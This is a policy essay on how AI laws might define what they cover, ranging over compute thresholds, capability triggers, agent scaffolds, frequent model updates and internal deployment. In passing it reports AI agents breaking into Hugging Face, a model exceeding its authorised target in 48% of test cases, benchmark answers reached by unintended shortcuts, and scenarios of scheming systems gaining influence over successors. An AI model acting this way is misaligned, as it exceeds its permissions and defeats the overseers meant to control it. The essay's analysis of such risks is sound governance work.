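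The sixfold figure probably does not hold for everyone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help large training runs much more than small ones. In a made-up example, one design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If many innovations are like this, a university laboratory gains less from them than a frontier company does. The calculation above concerns runs just below the frontier, so this problem affects it less than it would affect a forecast of what someone could train on a handful of chips.

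Ball had warned about efficiency in the spring of 2024, while the bill was still before the legislature. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that companies try to reduce the cost of compute whether or not a law gives them another reason to. A threshold based on the size of a bank works differently, because banks generally want to grow. The article's examples include an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about an eighteenth of the parameters. Another is Sakana AI's method for merging existing open models into a better one, which involves no training from scratch and so leaves hardly any operations to count.

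The article concludes that a legislature has two bad options. If it keeps raising the threshold to follow the frontier, smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities without being covered by the law. If it leaves the threshold alone, the law ends up covering much of the industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models would exceed a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with more new ones crossing it each year than the year before. It forecasts that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would instead cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. SB 1047's cost condition and yearly updates would also have limited the number of models covered, though it is hard to say by how much.

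### The defence: a cheap first filter

Advocates of compute thresholds mostly knew that small models would catch up. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the veto, explains why they wanted a threshold anyway. It focuses on "anticipated" risks, which come from capabilities that no model has yet but one may soon have, such as the ability to give an amateur real help with a biological weapon. Until then, the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a dangerous capability would probably appear first in a model larger than any before it. A government could set the threshold above GPT-4 and below its expected successor, and require tests of every model above it. If the tests found nothing alarming, the government could raise the threshold for the next generation.

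Like Heim and Koessler's first filter, the threshold would only determine which models must be tested, and any restrictions would depend on the results. This would cost less than testing every model for danger, which would mean thousands of expensive evaluations, most of them on models that could not plausibly do serious harm. The largest companies could afford that, but many startups could not. Transformer also considers thresholds based on the number of users or on a model's demonstrated impact, but objects that nobody can measure either one until after release.

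Transformer argues that cheating is not a major concern, because a company that trained a frontier model in secret would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. Legislators could account for models like o1 by also counting the compute used in reinforcement learning, or even inference, toward the threshold.

On this view, o1-mini and distillation weaken the case for a compute threshold less than they seem to. If a small model gets its abilities from a large one that the law required the developer to test, regulators have already been warned about those abilities. They still have to decide what to do once models that cost a hundredth as much have the same capability, a question Transformer expressly leaves aside. The scheme also answers part of Newsom's objection. A specialised biology model can be dangerous at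 a much smaller size, but a legislature can give such models their own threshold, as President Biden's order did at 10^23 operations.

The defence needs one thing to be true, though. New and dangerous capabilities have to appear first *above* the threshold.

### Frontier models under 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). Some of the models under this threshold advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and adds that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. According to a clarification that backslashN relays, the figures include reinforcement learning, so counting post-training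 compute would not put these models over the threshold.

This is much stronger evidence against a threshold of 10^26 than o1-mini was. o1-mini was a small model that had caught up with larger ones, whereas Anthropic, a leading company, set new records with models that SB 1047 would not have covered. The bill would not have required Anthropic to give the state a safety plan for these models or to test them. The threshold would have failed at the one task its defenders gave it, because it would have missed some of the most advanced models of the year.

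The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check the number. Nesov had guessed that models in the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 low-precision operations to train, and lowered the guess after Kaplan's post. A regulator relying on public estimates might have thought the law covered models that were exempt. Heim and Koessler had in mind better-placed outsiders, such as data centre operators, and may still be right about them. But the law would have to require someone to report the figures to the regulator.

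Kaplan's statement covers only one company, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov reads it as consistent with Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If they did, it matters a great deal whether a statute applies the threshold to each model or to the company. SB 1047 applied it to each model separately, so one large model would not have brought a company's smaller models under the law. Under SB 53, a company is a "frontier developer" if it has ever trained a model that large.

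The statement also does not show that training compute is useless to a regulator. The threshold may have been too high. A legislature could lower it to 10^25 operations, but if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a model at the new threshold would cost about $10 million, which many more firms can afford. The lower threshold would therefore exempt fewer of the small developers it was meant to protect. Under SB 1047, lowering the compute threshold alone would not have covered these cheaper models anyway, because the bill's second condition exempted any model whose training compute cost less than $100 million. And if better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for each advance, the legislature will have to lower the threshold again, although defenders in 2024 mostly expected to raise it.

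Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which includes many experiments besides any one model's final training run. A company's total compute could therefore remain a good sign that it is working at the frontier after individual models' training compute no longer is. This strengthens the case for triggers based on company spending.

### Triggers based on capability

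Newsom preferred to look at actual risks, which suggests a trigger based on what a model can do. Some versions of SB 1047 partly used such a trigger by also covering models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer defends this clause but admits that it is "a bit of a fudge". It would have helped with models such as o1-mini and perhaps with the Claude models under 10^26. But a developer could apply it only by comparing its finished model with others on benchmarks, so the developer would not know its obligations before training. The drafter would also have to specify a reference year, because a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 can do much more than one trained with the same number in 2024.

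Another candidate is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. He had voluntary limits in mind, but loss could also serve as a legal trigger, and it would reflect gains in efficiency that a count of operations does not reflect.

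As Kaplan replied, however, a limit on loss would miss reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data and ran the capability tests in different configurations, so small differences mean little, but this is unlikely to explain why GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could create its own safety problems.

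A law could instead name a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that this may work one day, if models show some clearly dangerous property that everyone knows how to measure, but they argue that it is premature. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether experiments in which models deceive their developers say much about how models behave in ordinary use. A dangerous property is also likely to emerge during training, when it is hardest to detect. Most of all, they want regulation to help the public find out which dangers are real, and a law that applies only after danger is proven can do little of that.

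A capability trigger also rewards a company for testing its models less thoroughly. Suppose the law requires strong security for any model that its developer finds able to help with weapons. One company spends months testing the full extent of what its model can do, finds the capability, and pays for the security. A rival runs a few quick tests on a similar model, finds nothing, and avoids the requirement. Companies can also avoid a compute threshold by stopping just short of it, but they give up some performance by doing so, whereas skipping a test saves money. Developers can misjudge a model even without this incentive, as OpenAI did when it underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

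Legislators could respond with a duty to test, but they would then have to say who must test, which requires a filter that works before anyone knows what a model can do. This part of Transformer's argument still holds after Kaplan's disclosure. Capability tests can determine how much protection a model needs, but something simpler has to determine who runs them. SB 53's drafters seem to have had similar priorities. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what California's Department of Technology must consider before it recommends new definitions for that law, including, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A capability trigger does badly on all three. A compute threshold does well on the first and, for models far from the threshold, on the second.

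Kaplan would not rely on any single number. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic proposes to combine tests of a finished model's capabilities, tests of its ability to escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new systems. The first two measures are about a model, but no test of a single model could establish the third, which is about how the company does its research. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes.

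## Systems built from several models, scaffolds and agents

Testing a model's capabilities requires running it in some scaffold, and the choice of scaffold affects the score. Outside the test, people use whole systems, which may combine several models, work for days on one request, and come from a company that trained none of the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give this as one of their reasons for regulating developers. They argue that a system's capabilities and risks now come partly from its scaffold and the computing power used to run it, and they mention suggestions that a model with enough time to think can match far larger ones. If so, a regulator who has cleared a model may still know little about the systems that use it.

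### Teams of agents

In June 2025 Anthropic described the system behind Claude's Research feature, which handles questions that need a lot of searching. A lead agent plans the work and starts sub-agents (three to five, according to *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*) that search along different lines at the same time. Each sub-agent has its own *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so the team can read far more than one agent could, according to passages that the programmer Willison quotes. The sub-agents send their most important findings to the lead agent, which combines them, and a separate step adds citations.

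A lead agent working with several sub-agents suits questions that split into many independent searches, such as naming every board member of a long list of companies. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. If that figure is a ratio, as the wording suggests, a team would score about 76 where a single agent scored 40. Adding sub-agents that ran on a cheaper, weaker model would then have nearly doubled the result.

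The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from extra computation rather than coordination between agents.

The gain was much smaller for a 2026 successor, Claude Opus 4.6, on a different test. Anthropic's system card reports results on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The model answered 83.73% correctly alone and 86.57% in a multi-agent system. The high starting score left little room to improve, but the multi-agent system still got about 17% fewer questions wrong.

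Teamwork may also have affected how the model found its answers. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reached answers in unintended ways in 0.87% of cases when working as a team of agents and 0.24% when working as a single agent. The system card's corrections mention 11 such answers for the team and three for the single agent, so chance may explain part of the difference. More agents also have more opportunities to come across a shortcut. If the difference is real, a developer that tested only a single agent would underestimate how often this behaviour occurs in the full system.

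To separate teamwork from computing, researchers have given a single agent and a team the same number of tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this for questions that take several linked steps to answer, and the single agent generally did at least as well. *PACE* (2026), a paper on what drives the performance of multi-agent systems, summarises several similar studies:

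- Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations with tools on six benchmarks. The benefit of adding agents shrank as the underlying model improved, and it became a loss once the model's baseline score passed about 45%.
- Ferreira and colleagues ran 23 models 5,500 times. Letting copies of a model debate one another often did no better than taking a majority vote among independent answers.

*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) found much the same with a recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which planned each of eight power systems twice, once as a single agent and once as a team. The team's chosen plan cost the same as the single agent's in five systems and slightly more in the other three.

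These comparisons depend on which tokens count, much as a compute threshold depends on which training operations count. Tran and Kiela count only the tokens a model uses for thinking. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) also counts the messages between agents and ends a task when the shared budget runs out.

The studies suggest that a rule shouldn't treat a system as more dangerous merely because it contains several models. But they mostly test whether a team of agents makes good use of a fixed budget, which is an engineer's concern. A regulator needs to know the most that a system could do, and someone planning a serious attack doesn't have to keep to a fixed budget. A team can use far more computing in parallel than one agent can use in its context window. This may be why Opus 4.6 still gained from teamwork at a baseline of 84%, well above the point where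 Kim and colleagues found a loss.

### One model, two scores

A scaffold can also make a large difference to a single model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in its *Results* on 17 November 2026, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

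The standard setup gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had the same weights in both setups.

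ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The table shows these scores and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
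| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The reasoning effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard setup but hardly at all with the adapted one. The model scored higher on the adapted setup with no extra reasoning than on the standard setup at maximum effort, and the run cost less. The most expensive run in the table scored 35.2%. A regulator who used inference spending as a sign of capability would have ranked these runs badly.

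ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard setup compares models on equal terms and the adapted one shows what a model can do with the software its developer built for it. A regulator worried about misuse mostly needs results from adapted setups. ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous skills, but keeping track of a long task is useful for many of them, including carrying out a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps.

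A tester may not know the full scaffold in advance. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a setup that let it write and run code, and the model built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how guards would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### A system-builder that trained no model

OpenAI developed both GPT-6.2 and the features that raised its score. In the next case, one company built the system and another trained the model.

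Physical Superintelligence, a startup in Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced its launch on 1 September 2026. On 6 November it published a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a quantum computing problem that had been open since 2008. The result means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that the company's research system ran many instances of a non-public Anthropic model on the company's own infrastructure and had a complete proof during the third day. The proof-checking program Lean accepted the proof.

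Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he does not know what role the startup's software played compared with the model. If the model was responsible for nearly all of the result, a good evaluation of the model might have revealed the capability. If the software mattered a great deal, part of the capability came from a company that neither model-level nor company-level rules would normally cover. A model-level rule places its duties on whoever trained the model, and a company-level rule that applies above, say, $1 billion a year in research spending would almost certainly miss a startup two months after its launch.

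A company-level rule would still cover Anthropic, which decided to share an unreleased model. The law could require a large developer to assess the outside firms that get early access, set conditions on what they do, and end their access if necessary. This duty would govern the developer's conduct and apply before any public release. It would probably work well when a developer supplies an unreleased model to a few partners it knows.

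A developer has less influence over systems that others build on a model anyone can rent. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6% on an earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, while a system that the firm Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%. The developer has still less influence once it has published a model's weights. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that developers of such models often can't monitor their use, and that people with the weights can frequently remove the safeguards using very little computing power. A rule on the original developer can influence what it releases, but not what others later build with the published weights.

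### When a change makes a new model

A model-level rule has to define when a changed model counts as a new one, because that determines when the developer must test again. Ball wrote in April 2025 that developers were already updating their models' weights almost weekly, to add features or fix faults. He expected the idea of "the model" as a single artefact to become even more outdated if models start to learn continually.

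ARC Prize's list shows how short the intervals between versions have become. It includes seven Anthropic models from 9 June to 9 November 2026 and two entries for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, dated 10 September and 17 October, the second with "1017" added to the name. The later version scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 72.9%. A law would have to specify whether a developer must provide a new assessment after a change of that size.

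If a developer updates a model weekly, requiring a full assessment after every update would mean about 50 assessments a year. But exempting small updates could let a large cumulative change go unassessed. Suppose each weekly update raises the model's score on a dangerous task by 1% of its current value. After a year, the score is about 1.68 times what it was (1.01^52). If the law requires a new assessment only when a version scores at least 10% higher than the one before it, the developer never has to do one. If the law instead compares each version with the last one the developer assessed, an assessment is due every ten weeks (1.01^10 is about 1.105), or about five times a year.

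A good approach is to compare a new model's capabilities with those of earlier models, as Anthropic does. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond the company's most capable earlier model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judges it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This approach avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, but it doesn't solve the problem that scaffolds can change while the weights stay the same.

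OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the company updated the scaffold of its coding agent, Codex, when it launched the model. The scaffold update and the model's own efficiency together made Codex 1.9 times faster on a test of web tasks than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also introduced an experimental feature that lets Codex keep notes when its context window fills up and search what came before. It planned to make the feature the default within weeks, when the model would already be in use. Under the definition Sun and colleagues propose, none of these scaffold changes alters the model. The EU's test for modified models would not cover them either, because it counts the computing used for further training.

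Sometimes a text file is enough to improve a model's performance. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 played the public ARC-AGI-3 games and wrote manuals for them. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then used the manuals to score 96.42, slightly above the human baseline of 95.4. Neither OpenAI nor Google had changed its model. The score is weak evidence of Gemini's general ability because the manuals covered the games in the test, but a manual for a dangerous task would also need to cover only that task.

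One advantage of a company-level approach is that companies could report at fixed intervals, without anyone having to decide which updates count. The reports would still have to cover scaffolds as well as models.

### Testing with strong scaffolds

Supporters of model-level rules can reply that a good evaluation already allows for scaffolds, as Google DeepMind's tests aim to do. The GPT-6 Astra results support this approach. Testers using the adapted setup would have measured between 96.7% and 99.9% at any level of effort, but with the standard setup they could have reported anything from 17.5% to 62.7%. Scores near 100% have little room to vary, but the adapted setup clearly gave a better idea of what the model could do.

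The main weakness is that a tester can use only the scaffolds available at the time. GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the Sol version scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI said two settings in its own software were enough for Sol to beat Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30%. By 25 August, Bedi's agent had won every level of the public games with GPT-5.6. The official score comes from a different set of games, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they differ so much that an early verdict based on the official setup would have been badly wrong.

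Many later scaffolds also come from other companies. The makers of Devin, a coding agent, put GPT-6 Astra into their own scaffold on the day the model launched. OpenAI could give some partners early access and test their systems, but it could not test every system customers would later build, or every combination of its model with a competitor's.

Tests can also miss abilities that appear only in long runs. Physical Superintelligence's system found its proof on the third day, so an evaluator who stopped after one day would have recorded a failure. Running every test for several days, with many copies of the model, would be expensive and would delay releases. A developer can set its danger threshold lower to allow for better scaffolds and longer runs, but it has to guess how much difference these will make.

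Testing the model alone can also exaggerate the danger. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one evaluation, but OpenAI ran that test without the safeguards it uses in its products. An assessment of the whole system would take account of safeguards such as monitoring and filters, but it would not apply if someone stole the weights and ran the model without those safeguards.

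Despite these limits, model evaluations are useful as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. If a model shows a dangerous capability in any realistic scaffold, the developer has good reason to act. If it doesn't, the result is only as good as the scaffold and budget used in the test, and it becomes less reliable as scaffolds improve and budgets grow.

### Making the system or agent the unit

Lawmakers could instead attach rules to systems or agents. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the EU's use of the word "models" in its frontier provisions was reasonable at the time but is becoming a problem, because systems and agents may replace models as significant sources of risk. Caputo suggests that regulators monitor inference compute, among other things. A large total of inference compute could at least alert regulators to an operation worth examining,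 even though the ARC-AGI-3 results show that spending is a poor guide to what any one system can do.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes one register for frontier models and another for autonomous agents. The model register would mainly show governments what developers are building. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training data and test results, but would not have to meet any safety standard. The agent register is meant to help courts. An agent might spend days signing contracts, hiring people and setting prices without its user's involvement, and a supplier who lost money would need to know whom to sue. Companies already register an address and a representative to receive legal papers, and Hadfield would require a similar registration linking each agent to a person or business responsible for it.

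Enforcement would rely largely on the people and firms that deal with agents. They would have to check that an agent's registration was valid, much as US employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. If an agent broke the law or failed to meet training requirements, the government could revoke its registration, and the agent would quickly lose most of its economic value. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch". In a more speculative version, agents could become legal persons that own property and can be sued directly. They would then also need assets or insurance to pay claims.

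Unlike a size test, this scheme would cover a small firm that builds an agent on somebody else's model. It also makes it easier to decide what counts as a new agent, at least for liability. A car keeps its identification number when the owner replaces the engine, and an agent could keep its registration when the operator switches to a new model. That would not work if registration also certified that the agent was safe. When Devin's makers switched to GPT-6 Astra, any finding about how the old model had been trained would have stopped applying to their agent. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether Anthropic's research system needs one registration or a new one for every sub-agent it starts. One for the whole system seems more sensible, since a sub-agent may exist for only a few minutes.

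The scheme works when an agent needs other people to do business with it, so it is weaker against the catastrophic risks behind most frontier rules. Physical Superintelligence's system could look for a proof without signing a contract or buying anything, and a system doing dangerous research could do the same. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without asking anyone there to check their credentials. Many of a developer's own agents work only inside the company, where no outside party would check their registration. Hadfield leaves open whether even the proposed register of models should cover purely internal use.

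## Risks that arise inside the company rather than in one model

A developer's most capable model is often one that only its own staff can use. Many model-level duties take effect at release, too late to cover anything the model does before then. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that model-based requirements will fail "by their very nature" to address the risks of this internal use. They say the same of the theft of research secrets, sabotage by staff, the quiet removal of an internal check, and models that are dangerous only in combination.

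"By their very nature" is too strong for the whole list. A legislature could attach a duty to a model's first use inside the company instead of its release, and that would still be a model-level rule. Some of the other risks involve no model to attach a duty to, so redrafting a model-level rule wouldn't cover them. Some may not need a new rule if trade secret, employment or company law already covers them.

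### A discovery made during testing

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models with the discoveries. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

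The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to internal models as well as commercial ones, to stop the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

In July Anthropic was able to publish results of this kind in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in production. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, and the companies are withholding the methods behind them.

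A duty to test models before release would not have required anyone to act on the December findings at the time. A duty that begins with internal deployment might not have either. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) use "internal deployment" for a system already doing useful work inside the company and distinguish it from development. A model that researchers are still testing arguably belongs to development. Rules on securing model weights would have protected the models but not the discovery, since an attack may fit on a few pages and anyone who has read them no longer needs the model.

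Better drafting could fix all of this. A model-level rule could require developers to test a model's ability to break cryptography as soon as the model can attempt it. It could also require them to protect dangerous results as carefully as they protect weights, and to report those results to a named agency within a fixed number of days. These duties all concern what a particular model can do or has produced.

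Existing trade secret law would probably help the companies against an employee who sold the findings, but it doesn't oblige them to warn anyone. The companies write that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't tell how long they took. A statutory deadline would at least give the government a standard for judging the delay.

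### What changes when a model stays inside

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argued in April 2025 that developers would use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else could use them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a company might keep its best systems to itself, perhaps permanently. First, automating the work of its own AI researchers, the scarcest and most valuable labour it could automate, might eventually be worth more than selling access to customers. Second, releasing a model would also make it available to competitors.

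A model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do, so staff have a reason to leave them off. Kwon and Casper report that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which an ordinary customer's chatbot can do. Users, journalists and outside researchers may notice when a released model misbehaves, but regulators may have to rely on the company to tell them when an unreleased one does.

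Much of this was inference in 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged. They had only a few public examples, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before release. There is more evidence now. The chapter *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated May 2026) cites system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which their developers all appear to have used internally before release.

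The prediction that companies would release less has a mixed record. Anthropic released models steadily in 2026. It paused general releases at the end of November, but for safety and security reasons rather than the commercial ones Stix and colleagues had expected.

Their study concentrates on two dangers. In the first, a company uses a system for AI research without knowing that it is "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), and the system gains resources and influence over its successors. In the second, automated research puts one company so far ahead that it accumulates enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders notice. Testing the model might detect scheming but not the accumulation of power, because a perfectly obedient model could be used for that just as well.

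Stix and colleagues addressed their recommendations to companies, but some apply to individual models and others to the company as a whole. They want developers to test each advanced system for scheming before internal use, and to give selected staff and government agencies a system card at that point. Both are model-level duties with an earlier deadline. At the company level, they want rules on which employees can use which systems, two permanent bodies to oversee internal deployment, and emergency plans drawn up with governments.

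Their review of more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts is good evidence that the omission of internal use is mostly a matter of drafting. They found that most of the texts allow a reading of "deploy" that is broader than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. Pistillo later found that it is still an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. California's and New York's laws do mention it, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the "extensive" use it refers to.

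Internal use is hard to define because it often has no clear starting date. A few researchers try a model on a side project, a team begins using it for code review, and some months later the company depends on it. Kwon and Casper argue that rules written for a product with a launch day are poorly suited to this gradual adoption. A legislature could avoid the problem by tying the duty to permissions, which a company grants at a definite moment and can log. For example, the developer might have to complete an assessment before a model can change the code that trains other models, or before more than 100 employees have access to it.

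Changes after the assessment are harder to deal with. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. If the company decides which changes are material and treats each one as too small to matter, it may disclose nothing until the next scheduled report. By then, the system may also have split into several variants, each adapted to different work. Comparing each version with the last assessed version would solve part of this problem, as it would for released models, but a regulator would have to take the company's word for what the versions were.

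Kwon and Casper see a circular problem. Regulators often need to know about a system before they can demand information about it, but outsiders have no sign that a purely internal system exists. Regulators in other industries avoid this by starting oversight earlier. Drug companies submit trial protocols before testing, and nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. The drug example shows that product regulation can begin long before a product has customers. An on-site inspector at an AI company, however, would need access to its premises and would see much more than one model.

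*Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists internal deployment and automated AI research among the three subjects that Apollo Research's governance team works on. For the rest of 2026, the team planned to concentrate on automated research and "AI Handoff", its term for people handing over significant decision-making power to AI systems.

### Research that speeds itself up

AI now writes a large part of the developers' own code. Stix and colleagues note that Google used AI for more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. They also note that in March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Kwon and Casper report that by January 2026 he had said AI was writing about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028.

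The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The other 60%, which includes waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before. The project now takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so research is about 1.6 times as fast.

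Anthropic's and METR's estimates from the summer of 2026 are about this size, both below a factor of 2. They cover only one company, and METR depended on that company's data. By mid-2026, AI seems to have been substantially speeding up research at at least one leading developer. It is less clear how far this holds for the others.

Faster research leaves less time to understand each model before the next one arrives. If the pace doubles, the three months between quarterly reports contain six months of progress at the old rate. A flaw in one model could also affect systems that have passed their own tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, imagine a developer using a misaligned model to create new models, update existing ones, or monitor its cybersecurity and research.

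A model-level rule can deal with part of this by requiring a developer to test each model for its ability to do AI research, and to limit what the model may change until somebody has reviewed the results. But the overall pace of research isn't a property of any single model. Suppose a company uses five AI tools, each with its own model, and each tool makes research 15% faster. If the gains multiply, research is 1.15^5, or about 2.01, times as fast, but an evaluator who tested any one tool alone would find only a 15% gain.

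Duties that apply to individual models can't cover the overall pace of a company's research, however well they are drafted. Someone has to measure that pace across the whole company, including the effects of staff and computing power. Trade secret, employment and company law don't limit how fast a company does research or require it to disclose its pace.

### Models that are dangerous together

The five tools need not interact to have this effect, but Ball and Ramakrishnan are also concerned about models that do interact. In their example, a developer's most powerful model is a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous, non-public data on biological threats. A much weaker model from the same developer has some of that knowledge. Tests of the agent find no dangerous biological knowledge, and the weaker model may fall below the threshold for testing. If an employee connects the two,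 neither model's assessment covers the combined system.

A rule could require developers to assess a covered model together with the other models and tools they connect to it. The assessment would then include a weaker model that the agent uses, even if that model was too small to be covered itself. Leaving out connected models is another drafting gap, and lawmakers could close it without treating groups of models as more dangerous in general.

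The assessment would have to cover only the combinations a company uses, because there are too many possible ones. Twenty models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The company would therefore need an up-to-date record of which systems it has connected to each other. Kwon and Casper warn that keeping this record may be difficult inside a developer, where one system can call on others, change code they depend on and start training runs, which makes it hard to say where the system ends. The duty to keep the record would have to fall on the company, though the record would mostly serve model-level assessments.

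Other law covers only some of these risks, depending on what the combination of models and other resources does. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. The danger may also come from the developer's other models, strategies and staff. Securities law already forbids market manipulation, whether a person or a program places the orders. No comparable rules cover, for example, a combination of models that could help design a pathogen but hasn't yet done so.

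### Secrets that are not in the weights

An *algorithmic secret* is a method that makes training cheaper or the resulting model better, such as a new architecture or a more efficient way to do reinforcement learning. Stealing a method lets the thief train new models and keep improving them, whereas stealing a model's weights yields only that model. If the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a thief who obtained a full year's improvements could match the victim with roughly a sixth of the compute it would otherwise need.

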